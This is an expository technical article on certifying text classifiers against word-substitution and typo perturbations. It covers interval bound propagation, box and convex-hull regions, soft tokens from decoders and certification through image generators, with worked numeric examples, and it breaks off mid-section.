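# Certifying text classifiers in continuous embedding space: when the guarantee holds for the tokens a decoder emits

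## Text classifiers, word vectors and what a certificate promises

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review, or a topic for a news story. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and small changes of wording that a human reader would think irrelevant can change the label. Robustness certification tries to prove that the label of a given text stays the same under every alteration in a given set. The proofs deal with vectors of real numbers, whereas text consists of discrete symbols, so a proof about the vectors applies to text only if the vectors correctly represent the text.

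### From tokens to a label

A classifier first splits its input into tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words, but a twelve-word German title in the textbook splits into 27 tokens. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and stores an embedding for each one, a vector that often has several hundred coordinates. A sentence of N tokens therefore becomes a sequence of N vectors. The classifier does arithmetic on these vectors to compute one score per label, then picks the label with the highest score. If there are only two labels, it can compute a single score and use its sign to pick the label.

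The network can compute a label for any vectors of the right size, including those that belong to no word. There are infinitely many such points between the embeddings of "film" and "movie", for example. Certification methods make use of this property, which also causes most of their difficulties.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) shows how easily the label flips. In its experiment, an attacker could replace any word of a film review with a similar one, such as "films" with "movies" or "made" with "delivered", and chose the combination that did the most damage. After the attack, an ordinarily trained classifier labelled only 8% of the reviews correctly. Adding randomly altered reviews to the training data raised the figure to 35%.

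### Perturbation sets, certificates and their limits

The set of altered inputs over which the label ought to stay the same is the perturbation set. For word substitution it has a simple form. Each position i in the text x has a list S(x, i) of permitted words, including the original, and the perturbation set contains every text that takes one word from each list:

B(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every i }

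Jia and colleagues built each word's list of substitutions from up to eight of its nearest neighbours in a vector space that other researchers had adjusted so that antonyms lie far apart. They then used a language model to remove substitutions that made the text implausible. The choice of substitutions matters because a proof that the label never changes is useful only if those substitutions should not change it.

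A certificate is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the set, where f is the classifier. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, still state the goal in this form, with the correct label y on the right-hand side. Running the classifier on every member of the set gives such a proof, and this is practical when the set is very small. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, counted 2,951 variants of the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." with up to three typing errors, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. But the choices for each word multiply, so a hundred words with a single substitute each already give 2¹⁰⁰ texts, about 10³⁰. The reviews that Jia and colleagues used had a median of 10³¹ variants and a maximum of 10²⁷¹, which is too many to enumerate.

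A failed search for a counterexample does not prove that a classifier is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with images of digits. A standard gradient-based attack, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, failed to change a network's classification of an image as an eight. Exhaustive search then found a permitted alteration that made the network classify the image as a two.

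A method that issues certificates can be judged by its soundness and completeness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define both in *No Soundness in the Real World* for a verifier that may return true, false or unknown. The verifier is sound if the label is constant whenever it returns true, and complete if it returns true whenever the label is constant. Either property alone is trivial to get, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. Getting both is hard because exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and every known algorithm can take impractically long in the worst case. Practical methods therefore usually keep soundness and give up completeness. Their success is usually measured by certified accuracy, the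 share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and for which the method also finds a proof.

A correct proof also applies only to the network it describes, which may differ from the one that runs. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers analyse a network computed with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. They built networks whose behaviour changed with such details of the hardware and software, and all the verifiers they tested wrongly passed them.

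Most sound but incomplete methods replace the perturbation set with an over-approximation, a larger set with a simpler shape, and try to prove that the label is constant there. A successful proof covers every altered text because the larger set contains them all. A failed proof is inconclusive, because the label may change only at points that don't correspond to any text. For word substitutions, the larger set can be a convex region around the embeddings of the permitted words, or simply a box with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate.

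### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to reason about a box is to push it through the network one layer at a time, computing after each layer a new box that contains everything the layer could have produced. This is interval bound propagation, or IBP. Gowal and colleagues write a box in terms of its centre μ (halfway between the limits) and its radius r (half the distance between them). An affine layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, changes them as follows:

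μ′ = Wμ + b
r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The radius needs absolute values because making a weight negative reverses the interval but does not narrow it. The other common kind of layer applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the new limits are l′ = max(0, l) and u′ = max(0, u). Finding the limits for every layer takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

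A made-up example with two neurons illustrates the rule. A one-word review reads "good", the permitted substitutes are "great" and "decent", and the three embeddings are (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3). The smallest box around them runs from 0 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 3 in the second, so its centre is (1, 2) and its radius is (1, 1). The two neurons compute x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1, which moves the centre to (−1, 2). All four weights have absolute value 1, so both radii become 2, and the neurons' limits are [−3, 1] and [0, 4]. After ReLU they are [0, 1] and [0, 4]. The final score is the second neuron minus the first plus 1.5, and any score above zero gives a positive label. The score cannot fall below 0 − 1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which certifies the positive label for all three words.

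If the constant is lowered from 1.5 to 0.5, the bound drops to −0.5 and the method returns "unknown", although the true scores of the three words are 2.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Part of the gap between the bound and the lowest true score comes from the box, which contains the point (0, 1), where there is no word and the score is only 0.5. The rest comes from IBP, which combines the second neuron's minimum, at (0, 1), with the first neuron's maximum, at (2, 1), even though no single input produces both.

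In a deep network such losses accumulate, and for an arbitrary network the bounds can be too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues addressed this by including the bounds in the training objective, so that the network learns weights that keep them tight. Jia and colleagues did the same for text, after working out interval rules for the multiplications and softmax functions in language models. Their classifiers kept 75% accuracy on attacked film reviews. IBP remains the basis of the best certified training methods on image benchmarks, according to Kaulen and colleagues, though the resulting networks generally do far worse on unaltered inputs than ordinary networks do.

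### How a decoder emits text, and why one would certify over it

Word substitution preserves the number and order of words, so it cannot turn "the acting saved a weak script" into "a weak script, but the actors rescued it". Huang and colleagues explicitly excluded paraphrasing systems from what their certificates cover, although paraphrases are a serious test. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) describes experiments that replaced words at random with dictionary synonyms in one condition and had a small language model rewrite whole sentences in the other. The rewriting reduced the classifier's accuracy more.

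A decoder can generate paraphrases of a sentence, though no one can list them all. It is a network that turns a prompt or a latent vector (a point in a continuous input space) into a sequence of tokens. At each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits u into probabilities by computing exp(u) for each token and dividing by the total. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

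Greedy decoding emits the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and would emit "the" about a third of the time. A decoder can also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, which makes sampling close to greedy decoding.

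Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they add each chosen token to the context before computing the next logits. *N-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning, explains that the model looks up the chosen token's embedding and uses it as the input for the next step. A slight change in the logits can therefore have large effects. If the logit of "the" rises from just below that of "all" to just above it, greedy decoding switches from "all" to "the", the next input jumps from one embedding to another, and the rest of the sentence may change.

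To use a decoder D as a source of paraphrases, one takes a latent region Z, a neighbourhood of the vector that decodes to the original sentence, and lets the perturbation set be everything D produces from it. The certificate then has to establish that

f(D(z)) = y for every z in Z.

This formula assumes greedy decoding, where each z yields one text. Under plain sampling, every token has nonzero probability at every step, so any z could produce almost any text. The guarantee would then have to be probabilistic or apply only to fixed random draws.

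Even with greedy decoding, the certificate is meaningful only to the extent that the decoder's paraphrases preserve the meaning of the original text. Bouri and colleagues use only word substitution, partly because generated paraphrases often change that meaning. When the meaning changes, the correct label may change too, and a certificate that the classifier's label stays the same would then guarantee an error.

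### Two meanings of "relaxation"

Choosing a token is a discontinuous step, which makes it difficult to handle both for bounding methods and for gradient-based training. The usual response is to relax the choice, or replace it with something continuous, but "relax" has two meanings here and only one of them supports a proof.

In optimisation, a relaxation enlarges the set of candidates. For example, a problem whose variables must each be 0 or 1 becomes easier when they may take any value in between. The original candidates are all still in the set, so a bound that holds for the relaxed problem also holds for the original. Jia and colleagues use the word in this sense when they describe the box around a set of word vectors as a relaxation of those points, since the box contains all of them.

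In machine learning, a relaxation is often a smooth substitute for a discrete operation. The standard example comes from Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*. Write the choice among n tokens as a list of n weights that sum to 1. A definite choice puts weight 1 on one token and 0 on the others, so it sits at a corner of the space of possible weights (a simplex). Maddison and colleagues replace it with

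Xₖ = exp((log αₖ + Gₖ)/λ) / Σᵢ exp((log αᵢ + Gᵢ)/λ)

where αₖ is the unnormalised probability of token k, Gₖ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and λ is the temperature. The largest weight falls on each token with exactly the right probability, and as λ approaches zero the weights approach a corner. At any positive temperature, though, every weight lies strictly between 0 and 1. The relaxed choice is never one of the choices it replaces. For the original purpose this does no harm, since the smooth version serves to supply gradients during training, and at test time Maddison and colleagues return to the discrete one.

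Replacing the emitted token's vector with a softmax-weighted mixture can badly undermine a certificate, as the four-word vocabulary shows. If each of the four logits varies by up to 0.1 in either direction, "all" still has the highest logit, so greedy decoding always emits it, which corresponds to a weight of 1. But its softmax weight at temperature 1 ranges only from about 0.39 to 0.49. A proof about every mixture in that range therefore doesn't cover the vector of the token the decoder emits.

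Mixtures of this kind, used in place of emitted tokens, are called soft tokens. They let bounds and gradients pass from a decoder into a classifier without interruption. If the classifier's label is constant over the relaxed region, is it also constant over the token sequences that the decoder emits?

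## Covering every allowed word choice with a convex region

If a label is constant over a continuous region, it is the same for every text whose embedding lies in that region. Such regions are easy to build for word substitution, because the list S(x, i) of permitted words at each position is known before the computation starts and no decoder is involved. In 2019, Jia and colleagues drew a box around the permitted words at each position, while Huang and colleagues used a convex hull around whole sentences.

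### The inclusion argument

Write φ(w) for the embedding of a word w, and g for everything the classifier does after it has looked up the embeddings. For a text of L words, then,

f(x′) = g(φ(x′₁), …, φ(x′_L)).

Suppose a region R contains the embedded form of every text in the perturbation set B(x), and g gives the label y at every point of R. Then f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x).

For any x′ in B(x), the embedding of x′ lies in R by the first assumption. By the second assumption, g gives y at that point, so f(x′) = y.

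If R consists of a separate region Rᵢ for each position, the first assumption is quick to check, since it only requires φ(w) to lie in Rᵢ for every word w on the list S(x, i). A review of 200 words with nine candidates at each position has about 10¹⁹¹ variants, but only 1,800 embeddings to check. The proof doesn't depend on how an attacker searches for a bad variant, so a cleverer attack cannot overturn the guarantee.

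Including points in R that match no word can prevent a proof from succeeding, but it cannot make a successful proof wrong. Leaving out a word is more serious, because the proof may then not cover the token the decoder emits. In the earlier four-word example, the softmax mixtures do not include the embedding of "all", the token that greedy decoding emits, so the first assumption fails. The set of all weighted averages of the four embeddings would include it, because one of those averages puts weight 1 on "all".

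### Ball, box and hull

A small example shows how much the shape of the region matters. A review consists of one word with embedding (0, 0), and its two permitted substitutes have embeddings (2, 1) and (1, 2). The classifier computes the score 1.5 − x₁ + x₂ and gives the positive label if the score is above zero. The three words score 1.5, 0.5 and 2.5, so all of them get the positive label.

A ball around the original word cannot prove this. Within a distance r of (0, 0), the score can fall to 1.5 − r√2. For r = 1 that is about 0.09, which proves that the label is constant throughout the ball, but the proof doesn't cover the two substitutes because both lie √5 ≈ 2.24 from the original. Enlarging the ball to reach them lowers the bound to about −1.66, so the proof fails.

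The smallest box around the three words' embeddings runs from 0 to 2 in each coordinate. The lowest score in the box is at (2, 0), where 1.5 − 2 + 0 = −0.5. No word has that embedding, but a method that checks the whole box has to return "unknown".

The convex hull of the three words is the triangle with those words as its corners. *NLP Verification* (2024) defines the hull as the smallest convex set containing the points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Because the score is affine, the score of a weighted average is the same weighted average of the three words' scores, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The minimum over the triangle is therefore 0.5, at the word (2, 1), and the hull certifies the label.

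Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs*, rely on the general fact that a linear function has the same maximum over a set of points as over the set's convex hull. For a purely linear classifier, the worst case over the hull is therefore the same as the worst case over the allowed words. No other convex region can give a tighter bound, because every convex region that contains the words also contains their hull.

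Boxes remain popular because they take little computation. A box needs only a minimum and a maximum per coordinate, whereas *NLP Verification* gives the complexity of constructing a hull as O(p^(m/2)) for p points in m dimensions. This makes explicit construction infeasible for embeddings with 300 coordinates. But construction means working out the hull's faces, and the calculation above used only its corners. Whether the corners are enough depends on what the network does next.

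### Pushing a box through a text classifier

For each position i and each coordinate j, Jia and colleagues take the lower and upper limits

ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(x, i).

The result is one box per word, and interval bound propagation carries the boxes through the network. The rules for affine layers and ReLU are enough for a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to each run of neighbouring words. An LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time, also needs a rule for products, because it multiplies its memory by other numbers computed from the text. Attention needs rules for dot products, which it uses to compare word vectors, and for the softmax that turns the results into weights.

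For the softmax, the weight of item c is largest when its own logit is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

upper limit = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ_{j≠c} exp(ℓⱼ)).

Swapping u and ℓ gives the lower limit. This calculation produced the range of 0.39 to 0.49 for "all" in the four-word example. Each limit is exact for a single weight, but the box formed from these limits is too large. If two logits each lie between 0 and 1, either weight can reach 0.73, so the box contains a point where both equal 0.73, even though softmax weights always add up to 1.

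The product of two quantities takes its extreme values at the ends of their intervals, so we only need to compute four products and keep the smallest and the largest. With [−1, 2] and [3, 4], the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, which gives the interval [−4, 8]. A dot product is a sum of such products, so we add their lower limits to get its lower limit and their upper limits to get its upper limit.

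At the end of the network the limits on the scores yield an upper limit U(x, y) on the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Jia and colleagues trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and this limit:

(1 − κ) · loss(x, y) + κ · U(x, y)

with κ = 0.8 for film reviews. The limit comes from ordinary arithmetic on the network's weights, so gradient descent can lower it in the same way as it lowers the loss. Training began with each box shrunk to the vector of the original word and widened it gradually to full size. The gradual start mattered. Using full-size boxes from the beginning cut the certified accuracy of a convolutional network from 72.5% to 67.6% on development data, and that of a simpler model that averages the word vectors from 68.8% to 46.6%.

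#### Moving the words before drawing the box

Standard pretrained embeddings place similar words near one another, but nothing makes a group of synonyms fill out a box. Jia and colleagues therefore passed every pretrained vector φ_pre(w) through an additional learned layer,

φ(w) = ReLU(A φ_pre(w) + b),

and drew the boxes around the results. The order matters because the layer acts on each candidate word separately. The method can compute its exact output for all nine candidates, and no interval arithmetic is necessary until the boxes exist.

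In the example with three words, let one neuron of the layer compute x₂ − x₁ + 2. Its values at the three words are 2, 1 and 3, so its interval is [1, 3]. The classifier's score is this neuron minus 0.5, which gives a lower bound of 0.5, as good as the hull's. Drawing the box before applying the layer widens the neuron's interval to [0, 4] and lowers the bound to −0.5. A suitable layer can map the words to points that a box fits well, and training on U(x, y) encourages such a mapping. This works only until the network starts to combine several words, because there are then too many combinations to compute one by one.

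Jia and colleagues could not train a convolutional network to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on development data when they used the pretrained vectors directly or drew the box before the additional layer. They also measured the width of the boxes, scaled by how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary. Certified training made the boxes narrower than those around the pretrained vectors for 78.2% of the words that had substitutes, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

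If the same idea were taken to its limit, all synonyms would share a single vector and every box would shrink to a point. Jia and colleagues checked what would happen if a classifier merged words this way. Because each word's neighbours have neighbours of their own, 19,122 of the 50,000 words ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that can't distinguish these words is completely robust to swaps among them, but it is useless for judging sentiment.

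#### How much Jia and colleagues could certify

The tests used 1,000 film reviews from the IMDB collection. The true share of robustly classified reviews was impossible to compute, so Jia and colleagues used certified accuracy as a lower limit and a genetic algorithm to find an upper limit. The algorithm keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly changes and recombines the most damaging ones.

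| Training | Convolutional network: certified | under attack | LSTM: certified | under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 0.3% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| With the bound in the loss | 74.2% | 75.0% | 63.0% | 64.7% |

For the convolutional network trained with the bound, the true figure lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, so the box reduced the share of provable reviews by at most 0.8 percentage points. For the network trained on randomly altered reviews, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Computing all 1,000 certificates took five seconds, while the attack on the same reviews ran for more than three hours.

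Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% with ordinary training to 81% with certified training. The certified network labelled only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, below the ordinary network's 89% on unseen reviews, which suggests that including the bound in the loss made the task hard to learn. The second task was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, and only the second sentence could be altered. The best model reached 72.7% certified accuracy and 75.0% accuracy under attack, while accuracy on unaltered text fell from 83% to 79%.

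Jia and colleagues deleted words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary from the reviews. Those words had no permitted substitutes, so a model could have achieved high certified accuracy by relying on them and ignoring the words an attacker could change. Certified accuracy always depends on the perturbation set, so a high figure may reflect a narrow set as much as a robust model.

### A few substitutions anywhere in the sentence

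Jia and colleagues allow every word to change at once. Huang and colleagues consider an attacker who can make at most δ substitutions, at any positions, which is a more natural description of typing errors. A box suits this case badly because it must allow a change at every position, so it also contains the sentence in which every word has changed.

Their construction begins with a single substitution. Let x₀ be the vector for the original sentence, made by joining its embeddings end to end, and let p₁, …, p_M be the vectors of the M sentences that differ from it by one substitution. The region for δ = 1 is the convex hull of these M + 1 points. For larger δ the number of sentences grows too fast to list them all. In the collection of short film-review excerpts that Huang and colleagues used, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a sentence had up to 206 variants with one typing error, 21,116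 with up to two and 1,436,026 with up to three. Instead of listing them, they stretched the hull for one substitution away from x₀ by the factor δ. The stretched region is the convex hull of x₀ and the M points

vₘ = x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀).

It contains every sentence with up to δ substitutions, which one can verify directly. Take a sentence x′ with k substitutions at different positions, where k ≤ δ, and number the corresponding single-substitution sentences p₁ to p_k. Each of these differs from x₀ only in the coordinates of one word, and the words are different, so the changes simply add up:

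x′ = x₀ + (p₁ − x₀) + … + (p_k − x₀).

The definition of vₘ gives pₘ − x₀ = (vₘ − x₀)/δ. Substituting this and collecting terms yields

x′ = (1 − k/δ) x₀ + (1/δ)(v₁ + … + v_k).

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so x′ is a weighted average of the region's corners and lies inside it.

Suppose a sentence has two words with one-dimensional embeddings, both 0, and either may change to 1. With δ = 2, the corners are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the sentence with both words changed, (1, 1), is the midpoint of the last two. Stretching therefore adds points, such as (2, 0), that lie outside the smallest box containing all four sentences.

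#### Bounds at the corners

Huang and colleagues assume that the network's first layer is an affine map followed by a non-decreasing activation function, such as ReLU. An affine function over the hull takes its lowest and highest values at corners, and a non-decreasing function keeps them in order. The method can therefore send the M + 1 corners through the first layer and record each neuron's smallest and largest output, without computing the hull's faces. From the second layer onwards, it uses ordinary boxes.

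This keeps the hull's advantage only through the first layer. In the one-word example, the first layer is the whole classifier, and the bound is 0.5. In a real network, the first layer's neurons are correlated because they all take the same sentence as input, and recording a separate interval for each neuron discards that correlation. Singh and colleagues later showed how to carry constraints like those of the input region through the hidden layers as well.

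#### How good is the stretched region?

Huang and colleagues considered the exact hull of all sentences with up to δ changes infeasible to handle. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) has since described it. The paper mainly covers images in which an attacker changes a few pixels, but the result also applies to word replacement if each word has its own embedding and a changed word may take any value in the box around its candidates. The exact hull is then the overlap of the full box and a stretched region of the kind that Huang and colleagues used.

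The difference shows up in the bounds on a linear score. At each position, find the substitution that lowers the score most. The exact minimum over up to δ substitutions adds the δ largest of these drops. The stretched region gives δ times the single largest drop, since one corner of the region applies that substitution at δ times its real strength. A box gives at best the sum of all the drops. Here are two made-up sentences, each with an original score of 5 and δ = 2:

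| Largest drop at each position | Exact minimum | Stretched region | Box, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 |

The stretched region certifies only the first sentence, and the box certifies only the second. The stretched region generally works well when a sentence has many positions of similar importance and δ is small, and badly when one word dominates. Both regions contain every permitted sentence, so computing both bounds and keeping the better one would be sound. The exact minimum is better still, and computing it only requires sorting the drops.

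A region's volume is a poor guide to how useful it is for certification. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that when the number of changeable entries is large, the stretched region has almost the same volume as the exact hull, while the box is enormously larger. But the stretched region has a few corners that stick out far, and a linear function can take extreme values there. In their tests on image classifiers, once an attacker could change more than four pixels, even the plain box allowed more successful proofs than the stretched region.

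#### What exhaustive checking revealed

Three typing errors in a short sentence leave at most about 1.4 million variants, so Huang and colleagues could run the classifier on every one and compare the results with those of HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which characters to replace. They tested shallow convolutional networks on the SST sentences.

A network trained adversarially, on the most damaging examples that HotFlip finds, classified 74.9% of sentences correctly under attack but only 25.8% under the exhaustive check. A network trained on the interval bound scored 73.1% on both, so comparing accuracy under attack alone would have favored the adversarially trained network by 1.8 points. Here too, the more robust network was less accurate on unaltered sentences, scoring 74.2% compared with 79.0% for adversarial training.

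The 73.1% comes from exhaustive checking, so it measures the network's actual robustness rather than how much the bounds could prove. It shows that lowering the bound during training makes a network resist alterations without an attack having to find them first. The gap between the two methods was much smaller for synonyms than for typing errors, at 76.5% against 74.6%. Each sentence had at most 5,136 synonym variants, and an attack misses less when it has fewer variants to search. It still missed some. Replacing "provides" with "gives" in one positive sentence changed the label to negative, and only the exhaustive check found this.

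The bounds were very loose for networks that had not been trained to keep them tight. Huang and colleagues suspected that the embeddings were partly responsible, since synonyms that lie far apart produce a large hull. They repeated the synonym experiments with counter-fitted embeddings, the kind Jia and colleagues used to choose substitutes, in which synonyms lie closer together. For an ordinarily trained network and a single substitution, the share of sentences that the bounds could verify rose by 33.2 points, the largest gain in the experiment, and accuracy on unaltered sentences fell slightly. In both papers, the same classifier design became easier to certify because the permitted words occupied a smaller region, which Jia and colleagues achieved through training and Huang and colleagues by choosing the embeddings beforehand.

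### Training inside the hull without a proof

One can also search a convex hull for adversarial examples. Dong, Luu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, object that earlier defences represented substitutions with balls that omit some of them or boxes that are larger than necessary. Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of its permitted substitutes. Gradient steps adjust the weights to increase the classifier's loss, and the classifier then trains on the resulting points. An additional term favours weights concentrated on a few words, which keeps the search near real substitutions.

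The hull here is the same region that a verifier would use, and it contains every permitted word, but the second assumption of the inclusion argument is not met. Gradient search evaluates the loss at only some points of the hull, so the highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst one, while a certificate requires an upper bound.

ASCC is still a competitive defence in practice. Bouri and Saoud (2025) compared it with the certified training of Jia and colleagues in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, using film reviews and three attacks. The convolutional network trained with ASCC correctly labelled 84.8% of unaltered reviews and between 74.0% and 75.5% under attack. With certified training, the figures were 81.7% and between 75.9% and 76.0%. ASCC is a reasonable choice for someone who wants good average performance and doesn't need a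 proof.

The results for BERT, a much larger pretrained network, are less reassuring. With ASCC, BERT was 87.8% accurate on unaltered reviews, but the TextFooler attack reduced this to 19.4%, compared with 10.3% for undefended BERT. TextFooler chose substitutes by its own rules rather than those ASCC trained for, so the result shows how little accuracy under one attack implies about accuracy under another.

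The term "certified robust accuracy" can mislead, because some papers use it for accuracy measured under attack. Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on film reviews for their method, which limits how fast the network's output can change with its input, but their results table gives 84.3% as the accuracy under one particular attack. Bouri and colleagues use the phrase in the same way for a successor method in 2026. They also count only texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack, so one of their networks can score 92.3% under attack but 79.4% on unaltered reviews. Limits on the rate of change could in principle support certificates by the inclusion argument, because they hold at every point of a region. But the tables count texts that survived an attack, so their figures are not comparable with the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues proved.

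### What the guarantee assumes

Both constructions require each word to have the same vector regardless of the words around it. The proof for the stretched region uses this when it adds up the changes made by separate substitutions. The proof fails if, for example, a network represents a two-word phrase as the product of two numbers, one for each word. If both numbers are originally 1, changing either to 2 makes the product 2, and changing both makes it 4. Stretching the interval from 1 to 2 to twice its length, with the lower end fixed at 1, only reaches 3, so the region misses a permitted phrase and the certificate doesn't cover every allowed word choice.

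Huang and colleagues therefore exclude contextual embeddings, which already depend on the rest of the sentence. A model such as BERT still has an input table with one fixed vector per token. Defining the region there and propagating it through all the layers that mix the words is sound, but the bounds can widen at many more steps.

The number of words must also stay the same. Inserting a word at the start of a review shifts every later word by one position, so the region for the tenth position would have to contain the original ninth word. Jia and colleagues named insertions and deletions as future work in 2019, and Bouri and colleagues still did in 2026.

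Classifiers that simply average the word vectors are an exception. Singh and colleagues observe that the average for any text, however long, lies in the convex hull of the whole vocabulary's vectors. They used this on a classifier that identifies a dish from a photograph and a recipe, certifying it against arbitrary changes to the recipe. Such a certificate makes sense because the photograph still determines the right answer. For a classifier that takes only text as input, it would mean the label never depends on the input.

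The list of substitutes also has to be fixed in advance. In the attacks that Jia and colleagues started from, the permitted words depended on the changes already made, and an attacker could replace the same word several times and drift away from its meaning. Jia and colleagues computed each list once, from the original text, and allowed one replacement per position. The resulting set can be specified and certified, but its members are not always good English. They had used a language model to check each substitute with the neighbouring words unchanged, so two substitutes that are harmless separately may clash. In one altered review, a "beautiful movie" became a "handsome movie" and "ca n't wait till" became "could n't wait unless".

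Bouri and Saoud raise the opposite complaint, that real attackers can use words that are not on the list. That is true, and no certificate of this kind covers those words. Their tests suggest that the damage can be limited. Two of the three attacks drew their synonyms from dictionaries not used in the certified training, and the convolutional network still lost only about six points. However, results from three attacks do not guarantee that the loss would be as small under others.

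A decoder does not come with a list of allowed words for each position. The tokens that can appear there depend on the latent region, so one would have to work them out from bounds on the decoder's logits before drawing a box around their embeddings. If the bounds are loose, hundreds of tokens may qualify where the decoder emits only one or two. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could be useful for models that generate text, such as translation systems.

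## Replacing emitted tokens with soft tokens

If a decoder passes soft tokens to the classifier instead of emitted ones, every step from the latent vector to the classifier's score is continuous. The decoder and classifier then form a single network, and a verifier can treat the latent region Z like any other input region, without needing a list of permitted words. Researchers have similarly certified image classifiers through image generators since 2020, and their results are the best argument for trying this with text.

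### Certifying through an image generator

No simple formula describes what fog does to a photograph. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, therefore trained a network g on pairs of original and altered images. It takes an image x and a latent vector z and produces an altered image, so a plain ball in latent space can stand for a complicated set of images:

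S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

The network was the decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns to encode the difference between two images in a latent vector and to rebuild the altered image from that vector. The training pairs for small colour photographs covered twelve kinds of damage, and the radius ε determines which of them the set contains. At a radius of 5, the set includes motion blur and compression but not fog or snow.

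Wong and Kolter used randomised smoothing to certify a classifier over this ball. The method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to z many times, classifies each decoded image and takes a majority vote. If the winning label has probability p > ½ under the noise, the vote stays the same within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 3.19 and 10,000 samples per image, Wong and Kolter certified 39.4% of the test images at a radius of 3.9, which contains half of the latent encodings. They certified none at 10.2, which contains three quarters. Each certificate had a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The noise vectors were about 23 long, so many samples came from near the edge of what the generator had learned, which may explain the failure at the larger radius.

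Smoothing only requires running the two networks, not access to their internals, so it would work even with a decoder that emits tokens. However, the guarantee applies to the vote over many decoded samples, not to the label of any single sample.

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) proved results about individual images over a much thinner region, the line segment between two latent vectors. They encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and decoding the points between the two vectors gave pictures of the head turning. An affine layer maps a segment to another segment, and a ReLU layer bends it only where some neuron's input crosses zero. Their method, ApproxLine, can therefore follow the path exactly by splitting it at each bend. When there are too many pieces, it replaces groups of short ones with boxes.

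The decoder had 74,128 neurons, and the classifier, which detected 40 attributes such as baldness, had 24,676. For the turning head, ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same at every point of the segment. In a second test, which added a moustache to a face, it proved this for 30 attributes.

Methods that kept a single convex region at each layer proved nothing on faces or handwritten digits. Mirman and colleagues explain that a convex region containing both end images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, an image of two overlapping faces that the decoder never produces. The exact path avoids such images.

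#### One network from latent vector to label

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, returned to a full ball, ‖z‖ ≤ δ, and joined generator G and classifier f into one network,

Q_z(x) = f(G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x))),

where μ(x) and σ(x) are networks that shift and scale the ball for each image. The obstacle was the generator's last layer. It used the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, whereas many verifiers handled only functions made of straight pieces. Other verifiers enclosed each sigmoid between two straight lines and gave up if the enclosed region was too large to prove the property.

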